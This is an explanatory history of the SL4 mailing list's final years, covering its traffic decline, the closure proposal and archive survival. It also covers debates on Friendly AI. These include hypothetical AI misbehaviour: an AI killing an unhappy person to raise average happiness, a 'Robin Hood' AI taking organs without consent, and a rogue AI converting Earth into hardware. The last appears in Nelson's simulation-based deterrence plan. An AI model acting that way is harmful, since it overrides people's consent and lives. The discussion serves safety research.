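# The SL4 mailing list's final years, 2007 to 2008

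## What SL4 was and which other venues existed by 2007

SL4 was a publicly archived email list about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and how to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky started the list in early 2000 and helped create a nonprofit for the same purpose later that year. The list's last active years were 2007 and 2008. By then its readers could have the same arguments elsewhere, including on similar email lists and on the blog Overcoming Bias, which was only about six weeks old when 2007 began.

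### The name and the founding date

SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the highest level of a scale Yudkowsky drew up in 1999. The scale grades people by how strange a future technology can be before it shocks them. The Foresight Institute wrote in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that readers belong at the level they can face with "calm acceptance", while lower levels seem boring and higher ones seem flaky. In an October 2000 email, Yudkowsky wrote that somebody at level 2, for example, should be able to think about exploring the galaxy without alarm. Level 4 covers superhuman intelligence and its consequences.

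In the same email Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone used the levels to measure what fascinates people, when he had meant what they can take in stride. Others took the levels to measure belief. A later LessWrong post, *Shock levels are point estimates*, criticises the scale on that reading, using two imaginary forecasters. The ignorant one gives a 20% chance to each of four technologies: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. The better informed one gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both sets of chances add up to 0.8, so on average the two expect the same number of new technologies. But if each has to name a single most likely future, the ignorant forecaster's contains none of the four and the other's contains molecular manufacturing, which looks like a higher shock level. Commenters replied that the scale had always been about comfort,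 and Yudkowsky's email supports them. The post also exempts level 4, because that level concerns a single technology, the one the list was about, and not a sum of many.

Sources disagree on when the list was founded. The LessWrong wiki's history of the site dates Yudkowsky's creation of the list and its chat channel to "around 2001". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000, citing the archive's index by date. The archive's messages support Rice's date over 2001. On 2 April 2000, Greg A (2000), the head of a small technology company, answered a message that another subscriber had sent to the list's address on 12 March. The later date may come from conflating the list with the chat channel, since *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the list's first chat.

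Message numbers in the archive generally rise with time, but they aren't always reliable for dating messages. Greg A's message has a higher number than the message Riikonen (2009) sent nine years later about the founding of Singularity University. Whoever assembled the archive seems to have added the earliest posts after the rest.

### Who posted, and under what rules

SL4 split off from the Extropians' list. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as transhumanist futurists centred in California who wanted to push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible and to get rid of governments along the way. (Transhumanists want to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind.)

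Yudkowsky had already tried once to form a more select group from that crowd. In April 1999 he announced a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, as quickly as they could (Yudkowsky, 1999). He approved each subscriber himself and hoped for AI researchers, science-fiction authors and Internet tycoons. Under the charter, subscribers could discuss only practical business and had to take philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable back to the Extropians. SL4 started ten months later and covered much of what that charter had excluded.

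Yudkowsky called SL4 a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. SL4's website described its chat room as less formal than the list and sometimes friendly to newcomers. It also mentioned considerable overlap between the people in that room and those in the Extropians' room, which ran on the same machine.

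The posters differed in background and style. Greg A replied to a March 2000 message forwarding a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that self-replicating technologies might cause something like human extinction within two generations. Greg A proposed spreading humanity's control of the universe through successive waves of automation, while limiting the growth enough to keep people human, and offered a commercial voicemail assistant as a working example. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote numbered critiques with references, and Yudkowsky wrote at length and with little patience.

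*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member, describes SL4 from an ordinary participant's perspective. The author had joined the Extropians' list in the late 1990s out of an interest in nanobots or cryonics, and followed Yudkowsky to SL4. Members discussed all kinds of wild ideas, but the main question was whether a general AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the author. The memoir lists Hal Finney, Eric Drexler, Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson among the big figures of the period, though its author is no longer sure which of them were on the list. It also recalls that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, out of frustration when the author failed at some basic probability. The LessWrong history similarly reports that Yudkowsky,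 after failing to teach people on the list to use the theorem, mostly stopped posting there and later turned to teaching rationality as a subject in itself.

### Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute

SL4 predates the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit people associate it with, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A note later added to Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) dates the Institute's creation to July 2000, about five months after the first SL4 email. The two were close from then on. Yudkowsky signed his messages to the list as the Institute's research fellow, and the Institute used the list to reach its supporters. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), an Institute newsletter sent to the list that May, thanked the donors of March and April for supporting Friendly AI research.

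"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. The capital letter marks a technical use, which refers to the AI's goals rather than its manners. The Institute's main early statement of the idea was *Creating Friendly AI*. According to Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), that document required the AI to study most human beings closely enough to separate their minds into three layers: what all humans share, what varies among them along a bell curve, and what belongs to the individual personality. The AI would then work out an altruistic morality from only the first two layers.

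Hibbard objected that only a machine that was already superintelligent could carry out such a study, and that until then its values would be whatever the programmers chose. He argued that programmers work for corporations and governments, which would choose profit or military power, so the public needed regulation and an agency to enforce it. The Institute's document had called regulation unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard also denied that a model of intelligence based on Bayesian reasoning was enough to produce intelligence, and he considered learning from reward fundamental. Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about how quickly each side expected the Singularity to develop. By 2006 Yudkowsky was telling people that he had moved on from the document's ideas to other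 approaches and higher standards, but he did not concede to Hibbard.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued again in June 2006, over a draft book chapter in which Yudkowsky had quoted a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that an AI trained to value signs of human happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and that nobody could have corrected this error earlier because the AI would have been too weak to make it. Hibbard (2006) replied that no superintelligence would confuse a smiley face with a person, and that he had already given up hard-wired recognition of happiness for recognition that keeps learning.

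Much of the later argument on SL4 uses two terms from decision theory. One is *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. One of Hibbard's suggestions from the 2006 exchange shows how much the details of such a rule can matter. (He wrote of reinforcement values, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose a machine scores the world by the average happiness of living people, on a scale from 0 to 10. If there are two people, one at 8 and one at 2, the score is 5. If the machine kills the unhappy person, the score rises to 8. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep counting the dead at the lowest possible happiness, which here is 0. The killing then lowers the score to 4, so the machine has no reason to do it.

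*Expected utility* deals with uncertainty. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a plan has a 70% chance of raising the score to 9 and a 30% chance of dropping it to 0, its expected utility is

0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3.

That is more than a certain 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility will take the gamble.

### The other email lists

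Both of the June 2006 messages were sent to SL4, the AGI list, the Extropians' list and wta-talk, a general transhumanist list. Yudkowsky ended his by inviting anyone on any of the lists to say what would be fair practice in quoting Hibbard. Hibbard ended his by asking someone to forward it to the Extropians' list, because his recent posts there had all bounced. He assumed that some readers of the other lists also subscribed to that one. The messages don't show how large the overlap was, and copying four lists would have been pointless if everyone had read all of them. But a person who cared about the safety of superintelligent AI could already follow a single argument on any of several lists, including SL4.

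The AGI list was the closest to SL4 in subject. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can deal with the whole range of problems humans can. The list was running by May 2003, when Hibbard posted his critique there and on SL4. Like SL4, it was a plain email list with a public archive, but its main topic was how to build AGI. Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, was a prominent participant. He held that researchers would learn what they needed to know about AI morality largely by experimenting with working systems. Yudkowsky answered that without a theory they could not even tell how much danger they were in. A separate Singularity list also existed, distinct from Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list of 1999, but it was not among the four lists that received the 2006 exchange.

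The everything-list had a different subject from SL4 but some of the same readers. Wei Dai, whose site now keeps the mirror of the SL4 archive, announced the list in January 1998 for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. He later found that many people from the Singularity Institute had been following the list for years, and told its members so in *everything-list and the Singularity*.

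### The blogs

The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about human rationality and errors of judgement. A few contributors wrote posts and the public commented on them, whereas any subscriber to an email list could start a discussion on the same footing as the founder. An early snapshot of the site, which Rice cites, lists 21 contributors, including Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman.

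Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had long debated each other, became the new blog's main authors. Yudkowsky (1999) had written to the Extropians' list in June 1999 that the two of them stood at opposite ends of its spectrum of opinion, although an average person would hardly see the difference. SL4 subscribers who had been on the Extropians' list would therefore have known both names.

According to his website, Yudkowsky (2008) blogged there daily from August 2007 through May 2009 and drew around a quarter of a million page views a month. He had suspected that he would write faster if he forced himself to publish every day, and he judged the experiment a smashing success. The traffic figure is his own and doesn't show how many people read the blog. SL4's founder was therefore posting daily on another site during most of the list's last active period.

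LessWrong did not yet exist in 2007. It came out of Overcoming Bias as a community blog where any registered user would be able to post and vote, with Yudkowsky's old posts as its first content. According to Rice, the domain name was registered on 10 December 2008, a test version went live on 26 February 2009 with posting limited to administrators, and posting opened to others on 5 March. Overcoming Bias then became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong's software was modelled on Reddit, with threaded comments that readers could vote up or down. Some early users came from SL4, according to the LessWrong history. Dai also moved, and told the everything-list that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong.

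## How far traffic fell, why, and when the list ended

SL4's traffic fell by about four fifths in the summer of 2008, from roughly eight messages a day to fewer than two. By then Yudkowsky had been blogging daily for almost a year, and LessWrong did not open to other writers until seven months later. The list continued at a lower level, with at least one busy week as late as October 2009. In 2011 a subscriber proposed closing it, and the response was muted.

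### Estimating traffic from message numbers

The software that built SL4's web archive numbered the messages, and each message's number is part of its address. Any two dated messages therefore give a rough measure of the traffic between them. Freeman's *UCaRtMaAI paper* (2007), a reply to Wei Dai about a proposed AI design, is message 17198 and dates from 21 November 2007. Mahoney's *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a question about recursive self-improvement, is message 18997 and dates from 15 June 2008. That makes 1,799 messages in 207 days:

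(18,997 − 17,198) / 207 ≈ 8.7 messages a day.

The calculation assumes that the software numbered messages in date order and without gaps. The earliest posts are out of order, but the numbers in the table below all rise with the date. Spam would make a period look busier than it was, and messages lost before numbering would make it look quieter. Two numbers, 15895 and 16600, come from old addresses on the list's original site that show the month but not the day, so the table dates both 15 August.

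| Period | Message numbers | Messages | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Dec 2004 to 21 Jan 2005 | 10488 to 10569 | 81 | 23 | 3.5 |
| 21 Jan 2005 to Aug 2006 | 10569 to 15895 | 5,326 | about 571 | 9.3 |
| Aug 2006 to Aug 2007 | 15895 to 16600 | 705 | about 365 | 1.9 |
| Aug 2007 to 11 Nov 2007 | 16600 to 17052 | 452 | about 88 | 5.1 |
| 11 Nov to 21 Nov 2007 | 17052 to 17198 | 146 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
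| 21 Nov 2007 to 15 June 2008 | 17198 to 18997 | 1,799 | 207 | 8.7 |
| 15 June to 16 July 2008 | 18997 to 19244 | 247 | 31 | 8.0 |
| 16 July to 2 Sept 2008 | 19244 to 19318 | 74 | 48 | 1.5 |
| 2 Sept to 12 Oct 2008 | 19318 to 19414 | 96 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 12 Oct 2008 to 14 Oct 2009 | 19414 to 20513 | 1,099 | 367 | 3.0 |
| 14 Oct to 20 Oct 2009 | 20513 to 20584 | 71 | 6.7 | 10.6 |

Traffic came in bursts, so a few quiet weeks are weak evidence of a decline. The list received only 81 messages in the roughly three weeks between Yudkowsky's *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) and his *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), but it averaged more than nine a day over the next year and a half.

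The low traffic from August 2006 to August 2007 is harder to attribute to chance. The list averaged between 1.8 and 2.1 messages a day, depending on the exact dates in August, which is about a fifth of the earlier rate. If the numbers are right, SL4 had already gone quiet once and recovered almost to its old level before the drop of 2008.

That drop was sudden. On 16 July 2008, Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AIs wanting to cooperate might merge instead of trading. The next 74 messages took until 2 September. At the earlier pace of eight a day, they would have taken nine days, so the slowdown must have begun by about 25 July. The last of the 74, Fox's *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (2008), announces the Singularity Institute's annual conference, with a press release attached, and asks subscribers to promote the event on their blogs.

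The arguments slowed too. In September Mahoney posted a draft paper on self-improving programs, and another subscriber replied the next day. Mahoney answered on 16 September. The next reply, from Denis in *A model of RSI* (2008), came almost four weeks later, on 12 October. A summer lull could explain the low traffic in July and August, but the list averaged only three messages a day over the following year.

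Jeff Kaufman's *Online Community Aging* (2011) graphs postings per month for SL4 and three other lists, including one for contra dancers in Boston and one about diversity in the Python programming community. All four still had some discussion, but far less than before. Kaufman thought that declining communities lose their active members slowly and may end with a discussion of whether to close the list. SL4 did have that discussion, but its traffic appears to have fallen sharply twice, with a recovery in between, rather than declining slowly.

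### Explanations for the decline

The usual account, as in the LessWrong history, is that Yudkowsky gave up on SL4 for Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, taking some of the list's users with him. In a December 2004 message about AI's economic impact, he had warned that the more a person has to argue against a question, the more their attention shifts to it, even if it is the wrong question. He was writing about questions from potential investors, but he could easily have felt the same about the questions he spent years answering on the list he founded.

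The dates fit this account poorly. The daily blogging began in August 2007, and from then to 16 July 2008 subscribers sent 2,644 messages, or between 7.6 and 8.3 a day depending on the start date in August, about four times the rate of the year before. The blogging clearly did not empty the list within eleven months, though nothing suggests that it caused the increase.

Yudkowsky was also still posting to SL4. On 10 November 2007, three months into the daily posts, he wrote to the list about how one might estimate when AGI would arrive, and Robin Hanson replied there the next day (Hanson (2007), in *What best evidence for fast AI?*). They disagreed about using whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, as the point of comparison. This exchange between Overcoming Bias's two main writers took place while the blog was running, during one of the list's busiest fortnights.

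The drop seems too sudden to be explained by subscribers getting used to reading Overcoming Bias and gradually writing less to the list. If many people had changed their habits this way, traffic should have declined gradually, but the list still received about eight messages a day in the month before the drop. The blog was also an imperfect substitute for SL4. Yudkowsky described his subject there as human rationality, and only the blog's contributors could start a topic, so somebody with a new idea about AI design still had a reason to send it to the list.

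Yudkowsky's departure for the blog Overcoming Bias may have more to do with the earlier slump. The blog opened in November 2006, in the middle of the slow months, and its first posts may have drawn away people who would otherwise have written to the list. But there is no message number for that November, so traffic could just as well have collapsed in September, before the blog existed.

LessWrong came too late to cause the 2008 drop in traffic, but it may well have prevented a second recovery. From March 2009 anyone could start a discussion there, so a person newly interested in superintelligent AI had little reason to look for an email list.

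Former readers gave other explanations when they discussed the list's failings on LessWrong in 2011, recalling events from two or three years earlier. One blamed the "trivial inconvenience" of having to subscribe. LessWrong users apply this term to a small obstacle that puts off many more people than its size would suggest. This reader had been willing to subscribe but expected that many potential readers would not be, and so commented on Overcoming Bias instead of posting to SL4.

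That is a believable reason for one person's choice, and probably for others', but it cannot explain the date. People had needed to subscribe since 2000, even during the ten days of November 2007 when the list received about fourteen messages a day, and they had been able to comment on Overcoming Bias since late 2006. Such an obstacle mostly keeps newcomers away, so its effect would build up as old members left and nobody replaced them.

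Another reader thought the bigger problems had been repetition, too little moderation and a lack of links, and singled out one subscriber who kept misunderstanding basic computer science. The archive gives some support to the complaint about repetition. In January 2005 Yudkowsky asked on SL4 what would count as a technical assurance that an AI is Friendly, and answered that it would be a tested model of the AI that puts essentially all of the probability on Friendly outcomes. In October 2009 subscribers were again arguing about how anyone could tell whether an AI was friendly, this time starting from a checklist.

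But repetition adds to a list's traffic, at least until people tire of it. The list also banned a contributor in 2006, around the start of the slow year, and that person was still complaining about it years later. Whether the ban had anything to do with the slump is guesswork. None of this explains what happened in July 2008.

The same 2011 discussion shows that memory can be unreliable on dates. One participant agreed with another that SL4 had had a lot of good discussion before Overcoming Bias started, but the examples that came up included Rolf Nelson's idea for deterring a hostile AI. Nelson posted that idea to SL4 in August 2007, nine months after the blog's first posts.

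Rival email lists are the weakest explanation. The AGI list and the Extropians' list were both available throughout SL4's busy periods. People had been copying arguments to several of these lists at once, which suggests that one list could gain traffic without another losing it. If one of them had picked up SL4's traffic in August 2008, its message counts should show a jump.

A more ordinary cause may be enough to explain the fall in July 2008. At eight messages a day, two people who each send two account for half of the traffic, so a few prolific writers losing interest in the same month, or one long argument ending, would produce a fall that steep. Counting messages by author for June and September would test this and show whether Yudkowsky was among those who stopped.

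### The last sustained discussion

Kaufman pointed out that email lists keep delivering messages to people who have stopped reading, so an interesting post can still start a discussion. Something like this happened on SL4 in October 2009, seven months after LessWrong opened. Subscribers sent 71 messages in under a week, a higher rate than the spring 2008 average.

Part of the argument was about what machines can check. Alan Turing had proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (2009), Powell cited a paper showing that this holds only for computers with infinite memory. A machine with *n* bits of storage in total and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This test works only in principle,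 because for a thousand bits the number of steps is about 10³⁰¹.

Meanwhile, a subscriber named Luke had tried to get the other subscribers to write a to-do list for building a friendly AI. The draft called for compiling the requirements for friendliness, then creating automated tests of friendliness and of intelligence, and then building prototypes and reworking them until they passed both. Luke complained that the others had answered a simple request with "arcane, esoteric mathematical bullshit". Matt Mahoney replied that they had done so because the first three steps were wrong, which made the other two useless (Mahoney (2009), in *to-do list for strong, nice AI*).

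Mahoney took friendliness to mean, roughly, doing what people want, with conflicts settled as an ideal market without secrets would settle them. A full definition would then have to describe what everybody wants and knows. He put the number of people at 10¹⁰ and the information that each has and nobody else does at 10⁷ bits, so the definition would need

10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁷ bits.

Luke called this impossible and asked for a definition of perhaps 10⁵ bits, adding that a programmer can often use an object without knowing everything inside it. Mahoney accepted that shortcut in a way, since his own short definition just pointed to human brains. But he thought any definition still had to settle who counts as a person, for example whether embryos, people in a terminal coma or future hybrids of humans and software do. He made the same objection to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal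 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

Mahoney held that an examiner must be smarter than the system being tested, or the examiner can't tell whether the answers are right. Luke's counterexample was RSA, a common encryption method, because finding the private key might take enormous computing power, while checking a proposed key is easy. Mahoney asked what the examiner should conclude if the AI answered that it would take 10¹⁰⁰ years to find the key because no faster method exists.

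That is a fair point about an AI that fails the test or pretends to, but it doesn't refute Luke's example for an AI that passes. Mahoney also supported it with a mistaken claim. He said that even if P and NP differ (meaning some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly), nobody would know which NP-complete problems were hard. In fact all of them would be, at least in their worst cases, because a quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for all. His point about RSA was stronger, because nobody has shown that breaking it is NP-complete.

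The exchange was lively by the standards of the previous autumn. Mahoney wrote on the morning of 20 October, Luke answered in the early afternoon, and Mahoney replied that evening. Luke still planned to put the to-do list online, with steps such as raising $20 million for research. If SL4 ended when sustained argument about AI stopped there, it ended no earlier than this exchange.

### The proposal to close the list

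On 13 March 2011 Gwern, a subscriber who also wrote on LessWrong, suggested formally closing the list. He said there was no shame in it, and that they could make the emails available as a single file and switch off the software that distributed new ones. He described the response as mixed and muted.

In a second email, he compared activity on SL4 with activity on the Extropians' chat list, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the discussion of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction. By his comparison, LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. If he was counting messages, SL4 must have declined a good deal further since 2009. Three messages a day on SL4 would mean 3,000 a day on LessWrong, which had a little over 15,000 page views a day at its peak, according to the LessWrong history.

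Gwern then copied the proposal to LessWrong, where he joked that it was almost spam, since anyone really interested would already be on SL4. When someone asked whether he planned to keep complaining until the list closed, he answered that he had made his case, and that repeating it with new statistics would not persuade anyone the first set had not. He said he would stay another month and then unsubscribe. He did, and reported that only spam had arrived after his last email.

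Discussion on SL4 had ended by the spring of 2011, but people could still post to the list. That October, Kaufman found "some" remaining activity, which is compatible with Gwern's report because a count of postings can include spam. Nobody seems to have acted on the proposal that year, and the date of the last genuine message is uncertain.

### How the archive survived

Hardly anyone on LessWrong objected to closing SL4 to new posts. People worried more about keeping the old ones accessible. One commenter did not mind closing defunct forums but wanted to keep linking to individual messages. Another asked why the existing web pages could not stay where they were, since they did not need a working list.

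Gwern replied that the domain name alone cost at least $8 a year and that he wanted the material to last until 2070. He estimated the total cost at more than $600 (at exactly $8 a year it would be $472), doubted that Yudkowsky would pay it, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030 at the latest. The Internet Archive's copy ended in February 2009, so it left out the debate of that October.

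Dai offered to import everything into Google Groups. He needed the original emails in a standard mailbox file, but his own collection went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the file a few years before but received no answer. Another user supplied a copy of the whole website dated 15 May 2011, but Dai would have had to convert its web pages back into emails.

The archive survives as a set of web pages on the mirror at Dai's own site. Their footers date them to 17 July 2013, more than two years after Gwern's proposal, so somebody generated the archive again. The text may not be exactly what subscribers received. Mahoney's message of October 2009 links to a domain that the Singularity Institute adopted only when it changed its name in 2013, so whoever rebuilt the pages seems to have updated addresses inside the messages.

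## Debates of 2007: giving an AI human goals and deterring a hostile one

The busy fortnight of November 2007 included a thread titled "Building a friendly AI from a 'just do what I tell you' AI". It seems to have started from an idea that a subscriber also put to Yudkowsky in a blog comment, which was to build an obedient AI that only answers questions, then ask it how to build a Friendly one. But even an obedient AI has to work out what people want when they tell it something. Tim Freeman offered the thread a paper he had written on that problem.

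### How Freeman's AI would learn what people want

Freeman's paper was called *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, a title he described as horrible. The AI it describes watches what people do and looks for explanations of their behaviour, rather than being given a list of human goals by programmers. Each explanation covers everybody at once and includes a guess about what each person believes, how their mind works and how much utility they attach to each situation.

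The AI has to guess beliefs and utilities together because behaviour depends on both. Suppose a man buys apples every week and leaves the pears. He may prefer apples, or he may prefer pears and believe that the apples are pears. Both explanations fit what he does, but the second also requires him to be wrong about the fruit. The AI assigns each explanation a starting probability using the speed prior, a rule that favours explanations that are short and quick to compute, so simple explanations usually outweigh the others.

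The AI then looks a limited time ahead and estimates the utility that each person would get from each possible plan. It combines the estimates for each plan in a weighted average and chooses the plan with the highest average.

### Dai's two objections

Wei Dai raised two problems with the paper. The first was how the AI should interpret a request such as "please get an apple for me", which leaves open whether to buy or pick the apple, and where. The answer depends on what the speaker hoped to bring about by asking, which depends on what the speaker expected the AI to do. But what the AI does depends on its beliefs about the speaker's expectations. Dai asked how the AI could break this cycle.

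Freeman replied that the cycle repeats fewer times than Dai thought. Each explanation of the speaker contains a guess about what the speaker thinks the AI will do, and the algorithm stops there. Any further "he thinks that I think" reasoning has to be part of that guess, and the preference for simple explanations keeps it short. Freeman couldn't say which shop the AI would choose, because the choice depended on how the speaker and everyone else had behaved before.

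This seems right. The speaker already has some expectation when he asks for the apple, so the AI is estimating a fact about his mind that its own later choice can't change. But Freeman showed only that the algorithm gives a definite answer. The simplest explanation of a person's past behaviour can still be wrong about what they want this time.

Dai's second objection was harder to meet. Take any utility function *u* that describes a person's choices. Multiply it by a positive number *a* and add any number *b*:

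*u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*

The new function describes the same choices, because whatever had the highest expected utility before still has it. A person's behaviour is therefore consistent with a whole set of utility functions. Dai saw no obvious way to combine one person's set with another's into an average for society. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utilities.

Freeman replied that his utilities are whole numbers with a fixed maximum. If everybody's utility runs from, say, 0 to 1023, the AI can take a weighted average. Multiplying by a large constant would push some values past the maximum and break the explanation, which would then not count towards the result. The range also limits which constants one can add.

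The limit rules out some scales, but it leaves a great many. Here is an example that comes from neither Freeman nor Dai. Alice prefers X to Y, Bob prefers Y to X, and the AI weights them equally. It has only seen each of them choose between these two options. It writes Bob's preference as 100 for Y and 0 for X. It could write Alice's as 10 for X and 0 for Y, and then the totals are

X: 10 + 0 = 10  
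Y: 0 + 100 = 100

so the AI chooses Y. It could equally well write Alice's preference as 1000 to 0. The total for X is then 1000, the total for Y is still 100, and the AI chooses X. Every number is between 0 and 1023, and Alice behaves identically in both cases.

What decides the result is the starting probability that the AI gives to each way of writing Alice's preference. Suppose those are the only two candidates and the 1000-to-0 version has probability *p*. On average Alice's preference then counts for

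10 × (1 − *p*) + 1000 × *p* = 10 + 990*p*,

which is more than Bob's 100 whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. No amount of watching Alice choose can move *p*, since both versions predict her choices equally well. It comes from how the programmers measure simplicity, for example from whether 1000 takes longer to write than 10 in their programming language. Alice would have reason to complain if she lost to Bob on those grounds.

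The programmers could require everyone's scale to run from 0, for the worst possible outcome for that person, to 1023, for the best. Alice's choices among gambles would then determine how much of that range lies between X and Y. But this rule assumes that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart, so a person who cares intensely about everything counts for no more than one who is nearly indifferent. Making that assumption is a moral choice, which the AI also can't infer from anyone's behaviour.

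Freeman also argued that people compare utilities all the time. If all we know is that one person wants to stay alive tomorrow and another wants to eat dinner, he said, we will agree that the first desire is greater. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer can carry out any procedure that can be spelled out step by step. Freeman said that anyone who rejected the thesis was reading the wrong mailing list. He took it to cover human thinking, and concluded that if people can compare utilities, there must be an algorithm for doing so.

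Even if all that is true, the algorithm would reproduce a human judgement, and people who agree about death and dinner disagree about closer cases. It also does not follow that Freeman's own algorithm would make the comparison the way people do. He was more convincing when he said that nobody can avoid the problem, since a Friendly AI will routinely have to choose between helping one person and helping another. He asked anyone with a better idea to suggest it.

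### Weighing help against harm

The "compassion" and "respect" in the paper's title are two weights. When Joshua Fox asked on the list why the AI needed both, Freeman (2007) replied in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* that the AI multiplies each benefit to a person by that person's compassion weight and each harm by their respect weight.

If the AI gives respect and compassion equal weight, it behaves like Robin Hood, taking money or internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needs them slightly more. Suppose a kidney donor loses 50 points and the recipient gains 400. With equal weights, the operation scores 400 − 50 = 350, and the AI goes ahead whether or not the donor agrees. If respect counts ten times as much as compassion, the score is 400 − 10 × 50 = −100, and the AI leaves the donor alone.

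The ratio can also be too high. Almost any action harms somebody a little, if only by using up oxygen, so an AI with respect and no compassion would tend to do nothing. Freeman thought that if it had a human metabolism, it would probably kill itself to avoid doing harm. He wanted the highest ratio at which the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime, and guessed about 10. If the victim of an assault loses 400 points and the attacker gains 20, stopping it at a ratio of 10 scores 400 − 10 × 20 = 200. The AI would stand by at any ratio above 20. Freeman suggested finding the right ratio by showing the AI videos of violent crime and having it compare what the victims lost with what the attackers gained.

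Dai's second objection applies to these calculations too. A ratio of 10 protects the donor only if the donor's points and the recipient's are worth the same. In the example of Alice and Bob, a change of scale that nobody could observe made a hundredfold difference.

Fox also suggested that the AI should discount the future at a constant yearly rate, to avoid odd behaviour near the end of its planning period. Freeman answered that this would cause other odd behaviour. Suppose the AI discounts utility by 10% a year, the economy grows by 20% and the price of a unit of utility stays the same. A dollar's worth of benefit now becomes 1.20 dollars' worth next year, which the AI values at 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08 dollars today. Waiting is always better, so the people it serves get nothing until something changes. Freeman also didn't know how to keep the AI's search finite without a fixed time limit.

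Some readers thought there were too many settings of this kind. Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog that built on the SL4 criticisms, said the paper came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he accused Freeman of adjusting parameters until particular cases, such as whether the AI would pay the grocer, matched present-day intuitions. Peter argued that an AI that understood human utility would work out for itself whether property rights are good for people. If they aren't, people should accept whatever better arrangement it found, provided they had other ways of checking that it was working properly. He also found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utilities from behaviour, though he hadn't read the source code.

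Peter's complaint is fair in the grocer's case, but he misses Freeman's main reason for the ratio. Freeman expected people who were doing well to want to get rid of a Robin Hood AI, and he wanted to avoid that conflict by leaving the vast majority no worse off. Even an AI that correctly maximised total utility would create losers, who would have the same reason to fight it.

### Nelson's plan for deterring a hostile AI

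Three months before Freeman's exchange with Dai, the list had discussed what people could do about an AI that was not Friendly. Rolf Nelson proposed deterring such an AI by making it doubt whether its world was real.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives the title of Nelson's first message as *How to Deter a Rogue AI by Using Your First-mover Advantage*. The message's archive address dates it to August 2007.

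Nelson asked readers to imagine two futures. In one, somebody builds a Friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone. Nelson assumed that nobody in 2007 could change which future was more likely, and asked what they could still do. His answer was to make a loud, public and credible promise with the following steps:

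1. If the Friendly AI arrives, the person who made the promise waits until things have settled down, perhaps until 2050, and asks it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed.
2. The copy gets the same goals, beliefs and observations that the original would have had, and the person runs it up to the point of deciding whether to destroy humanity.
3. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, the person switches it off and it never finishes its calculation.
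4. If it spares humanity and finds a harmless way to calculate, the person lets it finish.

A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the Internet. It couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might spare humanity in case it was the copy.

Philosophers had already discussed a version of this involving people instead of AIs. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) imagines a villain who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The villain can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded that the villain ought to surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that. Nelson, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), doubted that Elga would give in if someone threatened him this way.

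Nelson worked out how much doubt the plan needs in a draft on his blog that October. The hostile AI in the draft is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and trusts short programs more than long ones. Call its reward for taking over a real world 1, and its reward for taking over while leaving people reasonably free 0.999. If it attacks inside the simulation, it gets 0. With a probability *q* of being in the simulation, an attack is worth 1 − *q* on average, so the AI does better by sparing people whenever

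*q* > 0.001.

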